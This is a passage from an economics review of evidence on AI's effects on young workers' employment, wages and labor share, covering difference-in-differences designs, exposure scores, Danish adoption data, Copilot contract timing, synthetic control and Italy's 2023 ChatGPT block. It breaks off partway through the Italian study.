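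The other possibility is that AI did the damage through the skills that degrees certify. Colleges mostly teach knowledge that people can write down, and language models learned from written text. A high college share may therefore be another sign that AI can do the work. Controlling for it would be like studying whether smoking causes cancer while holding constant the tar in people's lungs. On this view, −0.179 is the better estimate.

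Both accounts imply the same correlations among exposure, college share and employment, so more payroll data of this kind would not show which is right. The comparison also lacks a group of graduate jobs with little exposure to AI, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%.

To separate AI's effect from a slump in graduate employment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations by the share of workers with degrees, and found some support for both explanations. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed, which a slump confined to graduates would not explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made little difference, which is consistent with a general graduate slump.

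Frank and colleagues favor the graduate slump as the explanation. Their unemployment records miss people who never got a first job, so they also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and this shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. Recent classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, so the shortfall was not limited to work that AI can do.

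They then used college syllabi to measure how much each graduate's courses covered tasks exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found work slightly faster than others. If AI had made those skills worthless, one would expect them to have found work more slowly. This is weak evidence against displacement, because the effect is small and students choose their own courses. Frank and colleagues think that settling the question will require records linking workers to firms' actual use of AI, which researchers have so far assembled mainly in Denmark.

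### Interest rates and the dispute over timing

The most direct challenge to an AI explanation is that the decline began too early. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, makes this argument using US job postings. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and then fell for the rest of the year. By June 2023, almost half of the job losses that the payroll study had then found among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's underlying model to outside developers only that March, and ChatGPT Enterprise, with the data protections that companies wanted, did not come out until August. Few firms could have rebuilt their operations around AI by June.

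Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze could look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or fired for a year. The 22-to-25 group loses a quarter of its members because everyone grows a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every other age group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. Postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which fits a general freeze better than a targeted cut in junior work.

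Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used published estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and found that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less rate-sensitive than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to language models. The most exposed jobs also did worse than average within both the rate-sensitive and rate-insensitive groups.

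That answers the claim that exposure is merely a proxy for sensitivity to interest rates, though not completely. The estimates come from interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on technology companies. In the within-firm estimates, the decline became notable only in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in their reply that the earlier losses were probably at least partly due to other causes.

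The employment gap for young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put most weight on this later widening in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August revision.

This is a good point, but it is weakened by the time a single cut in hiring can take to affect every age in a group. Suppose an occupation hires only 22-year-olds and permanently cuts that hiring by 20% in spring 2022. A year later, only one of the four ages in the 22-to-25 group has shrunk, so the group is down 5%. It is down 10% after two years, 15% after three and 20% after four. A single cut in 2022 would therefore produce a gap that widened until spring 2026 without any further shock. Real occupations also hire 24- and 25-year-olds, which shortens the delay.

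Interest rates could explain the whole gap, though, only if hiring in exposed occupations stayed depressed relative to other occupations even after rates stabilized and then fell. That seems unlikely from interest rates alone and more plausible from a lasting change, such as AI, remote work or a weaker market for graduates. If a single cut in hiring in 2022 was the cause, the gap should stop growing at about the point where the payroll data now end, so the next year of records should be unusually informative.

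In the unemployment records that Frank and colleagues used, by contrast, unemployment risk in exposed occupations did not keep rising after ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true, because graduates who are never hired usually cannot claim unemployment insurance and so would be missing from these records.

### Remote work

Remote work is another possible explanation, since it may make junior staff harder to train and it spread through many of the office jobs that are exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job postings to study the share of new hires going to junior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between that share and AI exposure in those data.

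Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP records and found the opposite. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior share 1.52 points lower in 2025, relative to 2019. The link between remote work and the junior share turned slightly positive.

The same method therefore identifies a different cause in each dataset. One dataset may be better, but the disagreement also shows how hard it is to separate two factors that affect the same jobs. In the ADP estimates, the coefficient on AI exposure was already −0.59 in 2018 and −0.64 in 2022, so movements over a third as large as the 2025 figure occurred before generative AI was widely used.

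### Putting bounds on a violated assumption

All these disputes are about parallel trends. In the payroll data, exposed and less exposed occupations did not move in parallel even before ChatGPT. In the panel from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking around mid-2020. It had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, then fell roughly another 18 points by June 2026.

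In 2023 the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a method for such cases. Instead of assuming that the groups would not have drifted apart, the analyst assumes a limit on the drift. A number M sets the limit. With M = 0 there is no drift, which is ordinary parallel trends. With M = 1 the groups could have drifted apart after the event as fast as they did before it, in either direction. The result is a range of possible effects:

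estimate − M × D ≤ effect of AI ≤ estimate + M × D

D is how far the groups would have drifted over the later period at the earlier pace. We can estimate that pace roughly from the 13-point slide over the 29 months from June 2020 to November 2022. The later period lasted 43 months, so D = 13 × 43 / 29 = 19.3 points.

| M | Possible effect of AI (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −18 |
| 0.5 | −28 to −8 |
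| 1 | −37 to +1 |

The range first includes zero when M reaches 18 / 19.3, or 0.93, so a drift slightly slower than that of 2020 to 2022 would be enough to produce the whole decline without any effect of AI. The real method uses the fastest earlier change instead of an average, and the jump in early 2020 was faster than the slide that followed. It also adds sampling error. Both differences would bring zero into the range at a lower M.

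The choice of M depends on how one explains the earlier decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute it to the end of a pandemic boom, in which case it should have stopped once exposed occupations returned to their old level. M after 2022 should then be close to 0, and most of the 18 points need a newer explanation. If instead a lasting decline in graduate hiring began in 2021, M should be near 1, and we cannot rule out that AI had no effect. A long record from calm years would help decide between these explanations, but this panel has only two years of data from before the pandemic.

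### How results change with the exposure score

So far the exposure scores have been taken as given. They contain a judgment that affects who counts as exposed, namely the 0.5 for tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. Suppose 20% of an occupation's tasks score 1, 50% need additional software and 30% score 0. With a weight w on the middle group, the occupation's score is

0.2 + 0.5w

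The occupation's exposure score is 0.20 if such tasks get no weight, 0.45 at the usual weight of 0.5, and 0.70 at full weight. A researcher who classifies occupations scoring above 0.5 as exposed would include this one only if the weight, w, exceeded 0.6.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculated how the 2023 scores change with w, the weight given to products that haven't been built yet. As w goes from 0 to 1, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. At the usual weight, it is 36.2 million. The right value of w can't be determined from data, because how much an unbuilt product should count today is a matter of judgment.

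Mouchel and colleagues also had seven newer AI models rescore the tasks, assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. They gave the models recent articles and details about each workplace, and weighted their answers to fit actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The exposure score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

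The payroll study sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, so their order matters more than the level of their scores. The old and new orders are similar at the usual weight, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical orders), but the correlation falls to 0.54 if only tasks that need no extra software count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative scores. With each of them, young people's employment fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one score. However, all of these scores tend to rank office work high and manual work low, so a shock to office work would show up with every one.

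Another approach is to measure what people use AI for. Anthropic publishes the share of Claude conversations that relate to each task and classifies the use as automation, where the model does the work, or augmentation, where it helps a person do it. With these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell about 10% for each standard deviation of automation use. Augmentation had no significant link to employment in that age group. The automation effect shrank steadily with age, to less than 1% for workers over 50. This is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would particularly affect jobs where people delegate whole tasks to a chatbot.

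A serious weakness of usage data, however, is that a platform's customers are not representative of the workforce, as Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?*. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from businesses. An exposure score based on conversations therefore partly measures who has signed up for the platform.

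Yin and Ogut repeated the same difference-in-differences analysis on Census survey data for 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the AI conversations used to measure exposure. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. With consumer conversations from the earliest release of Claude data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12-point fall in employment after 2022. With the latest release, the fall was 0.22 points. Business conversations gave a positive estimate, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For workers under 25, the sign of the effect depended on whether the exposure score was based on data from Claude or Microsoft's Copilot.

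Yin and Ogut then reweighted the scores to match the workforce, which shrank the estimates by 42 to 93%. This correction is not clearly an improvement, since it moves cashiers and office clerks to the top of the exposure ranking largely because there are so many of them. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted results as two ends of a range, which seems right. Their outcome measure, whether a person has a job, could also miss a young graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a cashier. The instability is more a reason to doubt the exact size of any estimate based on usage data, including the 10% for automation, than a reason to dismiss the payroll pattern.

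### From entry-level jobs to human influence

Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, its effect on labor share so far would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so the missing jobs come to roughly 1.1% of employment. If none of the people who would have held those jobs found other work and output stayed the same, a labor share of 53% would be at most 0.6 percentage points lower. The actual effect would be smaller, because young workers earn less than average and many of them did find other jobs.

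A large fall in labor's share of income could also go undetected in this comparison. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, model an economy in which AI adds the same amount to every worker's output on a task. Novices catch up with experts, the wage premium for skill shrinks, and income can shift toward whoever owns the data and computing power. Every occupation in such an economy might keep its staff while labor's share of income fell, and any loss common to all occupations would cancel out when they are compared.

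These comparisons measure workers' influence even less directly. A 23-year-old who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer has lost a preferred career, but the economy still needs her work, and in the disempowerment argument workers' leverage comes from that need. Demand for experienced workers in exposed occupations had also held up through June 2026.

The more worrying possibility is that firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually have fewer people who know the work well enough to check what an AI system does, or to do the work without one. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out are now about 26 to 29. The estimate for workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed fifth is −0.048 (standard error 0.033), which is too imprecise to show whether the shortfall persists as they age.

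## Comparing industries and workplaces

Payroll records cover employment and pay but not output, so they cannot measure labor's share of income. Government statistics by industry cover both pay and output. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses these statistics to compare industries more and less exposed to AI across US states, and concludes that AI has raised output and lowered labor's share of income. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not, and finds no effect on earnings or hours.

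### Exposure by state and industry

The same industry employs different people in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, has a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma. Johnston and Makridis use this variation to give each combination of state and industry, or cell, its own exposure score:

exposure of a cell = sum over occupations of (share of the cell's jobs × occupation's exposure score)

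Suppose programmers score 0.8 and drilling crews 0.1. If programmers hold 10% of oil jobs in Texas and 2% in Oklahoma, and drilling crews hold the rest, the Texas cell scores 0.17 and the Oklahoma cell 0.11. The job shares come from before the pandemic. With current shares, an industry that had replaced its programmers with AI would look less exposed.

Johnston and Makridis then follow each cell from 2017 to 2024. In simplified form, their regression is

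log(outcome) = cell + state × year + industry × year + δ(year) × exposure + error

The first three terms are fixed effects, meaning separate constants for each cell, each state in each year, and each industry in each year. They remove permanent differences between cells, state-level shocks such as a boom in Texas, and industry-level shocks such as a jump in the oil price. The coefficient δ measures whether more exposed cells did better in a given year than expected given their state and industry.

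Four invented growth rates show what is left to compare:

| Growth, 2019–2024 (%) | Oil | Retail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Oklahoma | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Oil grew faster than retail in both states, but the difference was 5 points larger in Texas. If the exposure gap between oil and retail is also wider in Texas, the regression attributes those 5 points to exposure. A national oil boom cannot produce this result, so the design is stricter than a plain comparison of industries. It also discards any effect of AI that is the same across states within an industry. If AI eliminated a tenth of call-center jobs in every state, the industry × year term would absorb the whole loss.

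In an article for the site ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston give the results by 2024 for a cell one standard deviation more exposed, roughly the typical distance from the average:

| Outcome | Effect (%) |
|---|---|
| Output | 10 |
| Employment | 3.9 |
| Wage bill (total pay) | 4.8 |
| Hourly wages, from a separate Census survey | 1.0 to 1.1 |

The working paper's abstract gives the output effect as 7% instead. Employment rose about 4% where AI needs a human collaborator. Where AI can do the task alone, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly.

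Hourly wages rose 1.4% for workers aged 22 to 30 and 0.95% for older workers, despite payroll evidence of weak hiring among young people in exposed occupations. Both can be true, because a firm that stops hiring beginners raises the average pay of the young people it still employs.

### How much of the gain reaches workers

Makridis and Johnston calculate that workers receive about 29 cents of each dollar of extra output. They start from a labor share of roughly 60%. If a cell produces 100 and pays out 60, a 10% rise in output adds 10, and a 4.8% rise in the wage bill adds 2.88:

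labor's part of the gain = 0.60 × 4.8 / 10 = 29%

new labor share = 0.60 × 1.048 / 1.10 = 57.2%

Labor share therefore falls by 2.8 percentage points, but the article reports a fall of five, nearly twice as much. The five most likely comes from subtracting one growth rate from the other (10 − 4.8 = 5.2). That difference approximates the *percentage* by which labor share shrinks (2.8 is 4.7% of 60), and the article seems to have reported it as percentage points.

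The starting labor share makes little difference. If it were 53%, about the current level in the main US series, workers would get 25% of the gain and the share would fall by 2.5 points. The output estimate matters much more. With the original starting share, if output rose by the 7% given in the abstract and the wage bill still rose by 4.8%, workers would get 41% of the gain and labor share would fall by only 1.2 points.

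In the same figures, labor's share fell because output per worker rose by 5.9% (1.10 / 1.039) while pay per worker rose by only 0.9% (1.048 / 1.039). This fits the disempowerment argument poorly, because the more exposed cells employed more people even as labor's share fell. Owners gained relative to workers, which could still give owners more political influence, but that is closer to the familiar worry about inequality.

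Nor do the 2.8 points apply to the whole country, since the fixed effects have removed whatever AI did to every cell.

### The trouble with 2021

The estimated effects begin in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to tools businesses were already using: GitHub Copilot for programming, Jasper for marketing copy, and Microsoft applications built on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model. They add that venture capital investment in AI startups rose 139% that year.

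These tools are unlikely to have changed the output of whole industries so soon. In 2021, Copilot was available only as a limited preview for individual programmers. Raymond and Dillon (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that its version for large companies did not launch until January 2023. Venture capital reflects investors' expectations, and in 2021 investors put record sums into startups of nearly every kind.

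The effect is also surprisingly large. Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the following three years. That figure is an average across firms, while the 10% figure is a gap between cells, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a 10% gap by 2024 is a lot to attribute to AI, since the tools were weaker then.

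Three other changes arrived at about the same time, and the fixed effects remove only part of each.

The first is pandemic demand. A national shift toward online shopping cancels out of the comparison, but a state where retailers run their websites would still gain more from that shift than a state where they mostly run stores. Retailers in the first state also employ more programmers, which gives its retail industry a higher exposure score.

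Remote work raises a similar problem. Within any industry, the cells with more desk workers could keep operating through 2020 and 2021, and desk workers' tasks are the ones language models can do.

During the technology boom of 2021, monthly hiring of technical workers at the large firms Raymond and Dillon studied rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of technical staff, then began to fall in March 2022. Cells with many programmers were therefore expanding in 2021 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

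Wages rose in 2022, a year after output and employment. Makridis and Johnston read this as firms hiring first and adjusting pay later, which is plausible, but firms do that in almost any boom. Profits also usually rise before pay, so labor share would dip at first whatever caused the boom. The better argument for AI as the cause is that the gap was still there in 2024, when a temporary boom should have faded and pay should have caught up. But remote work also lasted, so it could explain the gap too.

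Similar growth in all cells from 2017 to 2019 would not rule out a confounder that arrived in 2020. A more useful check would control for each cell's pre-pandemic share of programmers and its share of jobs that people can do from home, let the effect of each vary by year, and see how much of the AI effect remains. These two shares and the AI measure overlap heavily, so the estimate might be imprecise, as it was for young workers in the payroll data.

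Studies that measure AI use directly also have the timing problem. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, finds that cells where more workers reported frequent AI use in 2025 and 2026 had stronger output growth after 2020. Use in 2025 cannot have caused growth in 2021, so either the same cells adopted AI very early or cells that were already doing well later adopted more of it. The three economists call their estimates descriptive rather than causal. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by Highfill and Samuels, uses national industry accounts and finds that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

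In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) study the period since late 2022, which better matches the timing of generative AI. Industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the national pickup. Together, this evidence makes it likely that a good part of the effect Johnston and Makridis estimate came from the pandemic economy, though how much is unknown.

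### Danish workers and workplaces

Unlike the US industry data, Humlum and Vestergaard's data record who uses AI. Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, journalists, office clerks and teachers, to take a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it, and the researchers linked their answers to monthly tax records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

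They run two difference-in-differences comparisons, both indexed to November 2022. The first compares workers who use chatbots with workers in the same occupation who do not. The second compares workplaces that encourage chatbot use, about 43% of the total, with those that do not.

Chatbot users whose employers encourage use earn about 9% more than non-users of similar age, experience and occupation, and other users earn about 4% more. These gaps were just as large before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After adjusting for users' slightly stronger earnings trend before the release, the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. Without that adjustment, the bound is 3%.

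The result holds for people who use chatbots every day, for those who say they save more than an hour a day, and for those at workplaces that also provide training and a company chatbot. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Total hours did not change differently at workplaces that encouraged use, again within 2%. Young workers in several of these occupations have lost ground in Denmark, much as in the United States, and here the adoption data are especially useful. The share of early-career workers at encouraging workplaces did not fall by more than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encourage use, their adoption could explain at most

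0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

of a national decline of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter of it.

Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation for a raise, so this is weak evidence that chatbots caused the increase. Many workers also took on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work.

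### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' wage findings agree more closely than their summaries suggest. The US estimate is about 1% per standard deviation of exposure, and a Danish effect of 1% would be well within the 2% bound.

The employment results are harder to reconcile, with a rise of 3.9% in the US study and a change of less than 2% in the Danish one. They may differ partly because the studies compare different things. A US cell includes firms that opened after AI arrived, and Makridis and Johnston think new firms account for some of the added jobs. The Danish study compares existing workplaces with each other. If every firm in an exposed industry had expanded, whether or not it encouraged chatbots, the US design could detect the growth but the Danish one would not.

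Makridis and Johnston also point to wage bargaining. Collective agreements cover roughly 82% of Danish workers and about 12% of Americans, so Danish pay might respond slowly to productivity. This concern is reasonable for teachers, whose pay is set centrally, but less convincing for software developers and marketing staff, who mostly negotiate individually and for whom Humlum and Vestergaard also find no significant effect. Wage bargaining would not explain flat employment either, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones. In the US data, the employment gains were concentrated in states where workers change jobs often. If easy movement between jobs produces the gains, we would expect to see them in Denmark too.

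The more important difference is in what each study measures. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not see whether output rose after chatbots arrived. Suppose chatbots raised output at a Danish workplace by 3% and left pay and hours alone. A labor share of 60% would fall to

60 / 1.03 = 58.3%

and the study would correctly report no effect on earnings. Flat pay is therefore compatible with a falling labor share, and also with no change at all if the time saved produced nothing of value. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, report something like the first case. They find that AI adoption raised labor productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment, because the firms gave each worker more capital to work with. Workers at these firms also earned higher wages, so the effect on labor share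 could go either way.

The two studies don't conflict enough to show that either is wrong. The Danish study isolates AI's effects better, but only the US study measures labor share. Both stop at the end of 2024, before companies could buy enterprise versions of coding agents such as Claude Code.

### What adoption data fix and what they introduce

Adoption data distinguish firms that use AI from firms that could use it but don't. Humlum and Vestergaard used such data to show that the decline in early-career jobs was not concentrated among employers that had adopted AI.

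But comparing adopters with non-adopters has its own problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink's 2026 working paper *AI and Labor Around the World*: adoption is a choice, researchers measure it poorly, firms may act before they adopt, and adopters may affect non-adopters.

The 9% earnings premium in Denmark is a clear case of the first problem, since all of it predates the technology. Firms differ in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, finds that firms that adopt AI are larger, more productive and better paying. This makes it hard to interpret results like those in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. It finds that the firms spending most on AI increased employment by about 10%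 after adopting it. AI may have helped them grow, but growing firms also have more money to spend on AI.

Raymond and Dillon show how badly selection can mislead. Using GitHub Copilot license records from 5,414 large firms, they first make the usual comparison of adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release. Adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. A researcher could therefore conclude that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on which measure they used. Both numbers mainly reflect the boom of 2021, when future adopters hired unusually fast. Their hiring later fell from that peak, but the people they had hired stayed.

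Measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller. *How You Ask Matters* is the subtitle of a report on surveys of firms by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, and the problem is worse when employees use AI that their employer knows nothing about. In Danish workplaces with no policy, training or company chatbot, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged use, the figures were 76% and 18%. The workplace comparison therefore captures

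difference between workplaces ≈ (0.18 − 0.07) × effect of daily use

if daily use is what matters. A bound of 2% on the left side allows an effect of up to 18% from moving a whole workplace from no daily use to universal daily use. If having used a chatbot at all is what matters, the bound is about 6%. The "precise null" for workplaces is precise about encouragement, and much less so about AI. The comparison of individual workers does not have this weakness to the same degree, since the comparison group there consists of people who said they did not use chatbots.

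If adopters and non-adopters both stop hiring junior staff because they expect better AI, comparing them shows no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the decline in early-career jobs. They argue that other spillovers must be small, because adopters whose own employment and pay have not changed can hardly affect non-adopters, and because 99.5% of non-users report no effect on their earnings. That reasoning is sound for spillovers from adopters, but it does not cover freezes based on expectations, which can happen without any adopters. Such a freeze would still be an effect of AI, and would reduce young workers' bargaining power just as much as one caused by adoption.

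### Using contract dates in place of choice

Raymond and Dillon get around self-selection by using the timing of firms' contract reviews. All the firms in their sample already used GitHub to store and manage code before Copilot's enterprise launch, and each had a contract review on a date fixed before Copilot went on sale. A large company finds it much easier to buy a new product during a scheduled review, when its lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. Some firms had their first review early in 2023 and others much later. The date affected when they bought Copilot, but should have had nothing to do with how many programmers they needed.

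A year after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Only about a fifth of firms adopted because of the review, so the effect on those firms must be several times larger:

effect of adopting = effect of a review on hiring / effect of a review on adoption

Raymond and Dillon estimate a 29% drop in technical hiring, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. (Dividing 7.6 by 0.2 gives 38, but they work in logarithms and use quarterly hiring for this step.) The decline was mostly among beginners in jobs that consist largely of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40%. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before but became choosier about their qualifications.

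The calculation works only if reviews affect hiring through Copilot alone, which might not be true if, for example, they coincide with annual budget decisions. Raymond and Dillon found that reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and that reviews after the launch had no effect on hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. Firms with early reviews were somewhat larger, but allowing for different trends by size did not change the results. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though Microsoft would not obviously want a finding that Copilot reduces hiring of young programmers.

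This evidence that AI caused a change in hiring is stronger than the evidence against one from either the payroll comparison or the Danish null result. But it covers only one product, at large firms that adopted it because a meeting happened to be due, and programmers those firms turned away may have found work elsewhere. Technical hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to broader causes.

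The hiring result conflicts less with the Danish findings than it first appears to. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is less than 0.2% of the average firm's workforce, and the firms did not lay people off, so total headcount barely moved in the first year. A study that can detect a 2% change in total hours would miss a change this small. The Danish test on early-career workers is more sensitive and still found no effect, but most of the occupations it covers involve little coding.

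Contract dates could also help in studying labor share, because they vary among firms that went through the same pandemic and technology boom. Raymond and Dillon did not measure revenue or pay. Linking the review dates to company accounts would show how much of any extra output at these firms went to their workers.

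## Bans, synthetic controls and comparisons between countries

Comparing workers, industries or firms within one country cancels out whatever effect AI had on all of them. Comparing countries can recover some of that common effect if access to AI changed in one country but not in others, or if people in one country took it up much faster. Italy met the first condition for four weeks in 2023. Many countries meet the second, but they differ in so many other ways that it is hard to learn much from comparing them.

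### Building a synthetic country

When an event affects a single country, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Card and Krueger chose the state next door. Synthetic control instead calculates a comparison by blending several unaffected places. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to study how terrorism had affected the Basque economy. A blend often resembles the affected place better than any single place does, as Abadie explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021).

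The researcher first assembles a donor pool, meaning a set of similar places that the event did not touch. A computer then finds the weights that make the blend follow the affected country as closely as possible before the event:

minimize Σ (Y₁ₜ − w₂Y₂ₜ − w₃Y₃ₜ − …)² over the years before the event

with every w at least 0, and all of them adding up to 1

Y₁ₜ is the affected country's outcome in year t, and the other Ys are the donors' outcomes. Abadie's general version also matches characteristics that help predict the outcome, such as income per person. The weights stay fixed after the event, and the effect in each year is the gap between the country's outcome and its blend's.

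An invented example, with labor share in percent:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 60 | 59 | 58 | 55.5 |
| Donor A | 64 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| Donor B | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Donor C | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| Half A, half B | 60 | 59 | 58 | 57 |

An equal blend of A and B matches the affected country exactly up to 2021, so C gets a weight of zero. In 2025 the blend is at 57 and the country is at 55.5, so the estimated effect is −1.5 points. A difference-in-differences that weights all three donors equally would give −3.5, because the donors' average is the same in 2025 as it was before the event, while the affected country fell 3.5 points below its own earlier average. Two of those points come from a decline that was already under way.

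The limits on the weights keep the estimate close to real data. If a country's labor share were lower than every donor's, no weighted average could match it, and the researcher would see the poor fit. If negative weights were allowed, a computer could match almost anything by extrapolating. A good fit over three years, as in the table, could still be luck, so the method needs a long record from before the event.

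### Placebo tests

A gap of 1.5 points might also be ordinary noise. To check, researchers pretend that each donor in turn was the affected country, build a synthetic version of it from the others, and measure its gap after the event. This is a placebo test. Its p-value is the share of all N countries, including the one really affected, whose gap is at least as large as the real one:

p = (countries with a gap at least as large) / N

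Researchers usually measure each gap relative to how well the blend fitted before the event. With 20 donors, N is 21, so even if the affected country has the largest gap, p is 1/21, or 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one donor has a larger gap, p doubles to 9.5%. Researchers also tend to drop donors that fit badly before the event, and dropping two raises the minimum p to 1/19, or 5.3%, so no effect, however large, could be significant at that threshold.

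Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, propose leaving out two places at a time, which produces many more comparisons and a finer scale of p-values. They tried this on a standard case, California's 1988 law raising cigarette taxes. With 39 states, the p-value fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, but the method could help more with a smaller pool of places.

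The refined test still assumes that every place was equally likely to be the affected one. Lei and Sudijono calculate that the California result could lose its statistical significance if states' chances differed from an equal share by a factor of about 1.4. That margin is small for similar studies of AI, because rich countries with many office workers were always much more likely to become heavy users.

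Synthetic difference-in-differences combines difference-in-differences with synthetic control. In *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018) weight the donors so that their average runs parallel to the affected place before the event, but need not match its level. They also give more weight to the pre-event years that best predict the donors' later outcomes, then run an ordinary difference-in-differences on the weighted data. For California's law, ordinary difference-in-differences gives a fall of 27.4 packs of cigarettes per person a year, synthetic control gives 19.8, and the combined method gives 13.4. All three use the same states and years, so the choice of method alone can double an estimate.

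### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for several days after finding a flaw that let some users see other people's chat histories. Italy's data protection authority decided that the company was breaking privacy law and ordered it on March 30 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day. It restored the service in Italy on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to training on their data.

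The timing of the block makes the episode useful. The regulator acted over privacy and gave no public warning, so the block was unrelated to the state of the Italian economy and firms could not prepare for it.

Software developers were an obvious group to study because GitHub, where many of them store code, keeps a public, timestamped record of work on open projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France while the block was still in force. They reported that Italian output, measured by releases (finished versions of software that others can install), fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. Among users who listed an employer, only 2.4% made a release on a typical day. The estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, so the 95%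 interval runs from a fall of about 9% to one of about 91%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They expanded the sample to over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group, and counted any productive action, such as submitting code. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it.

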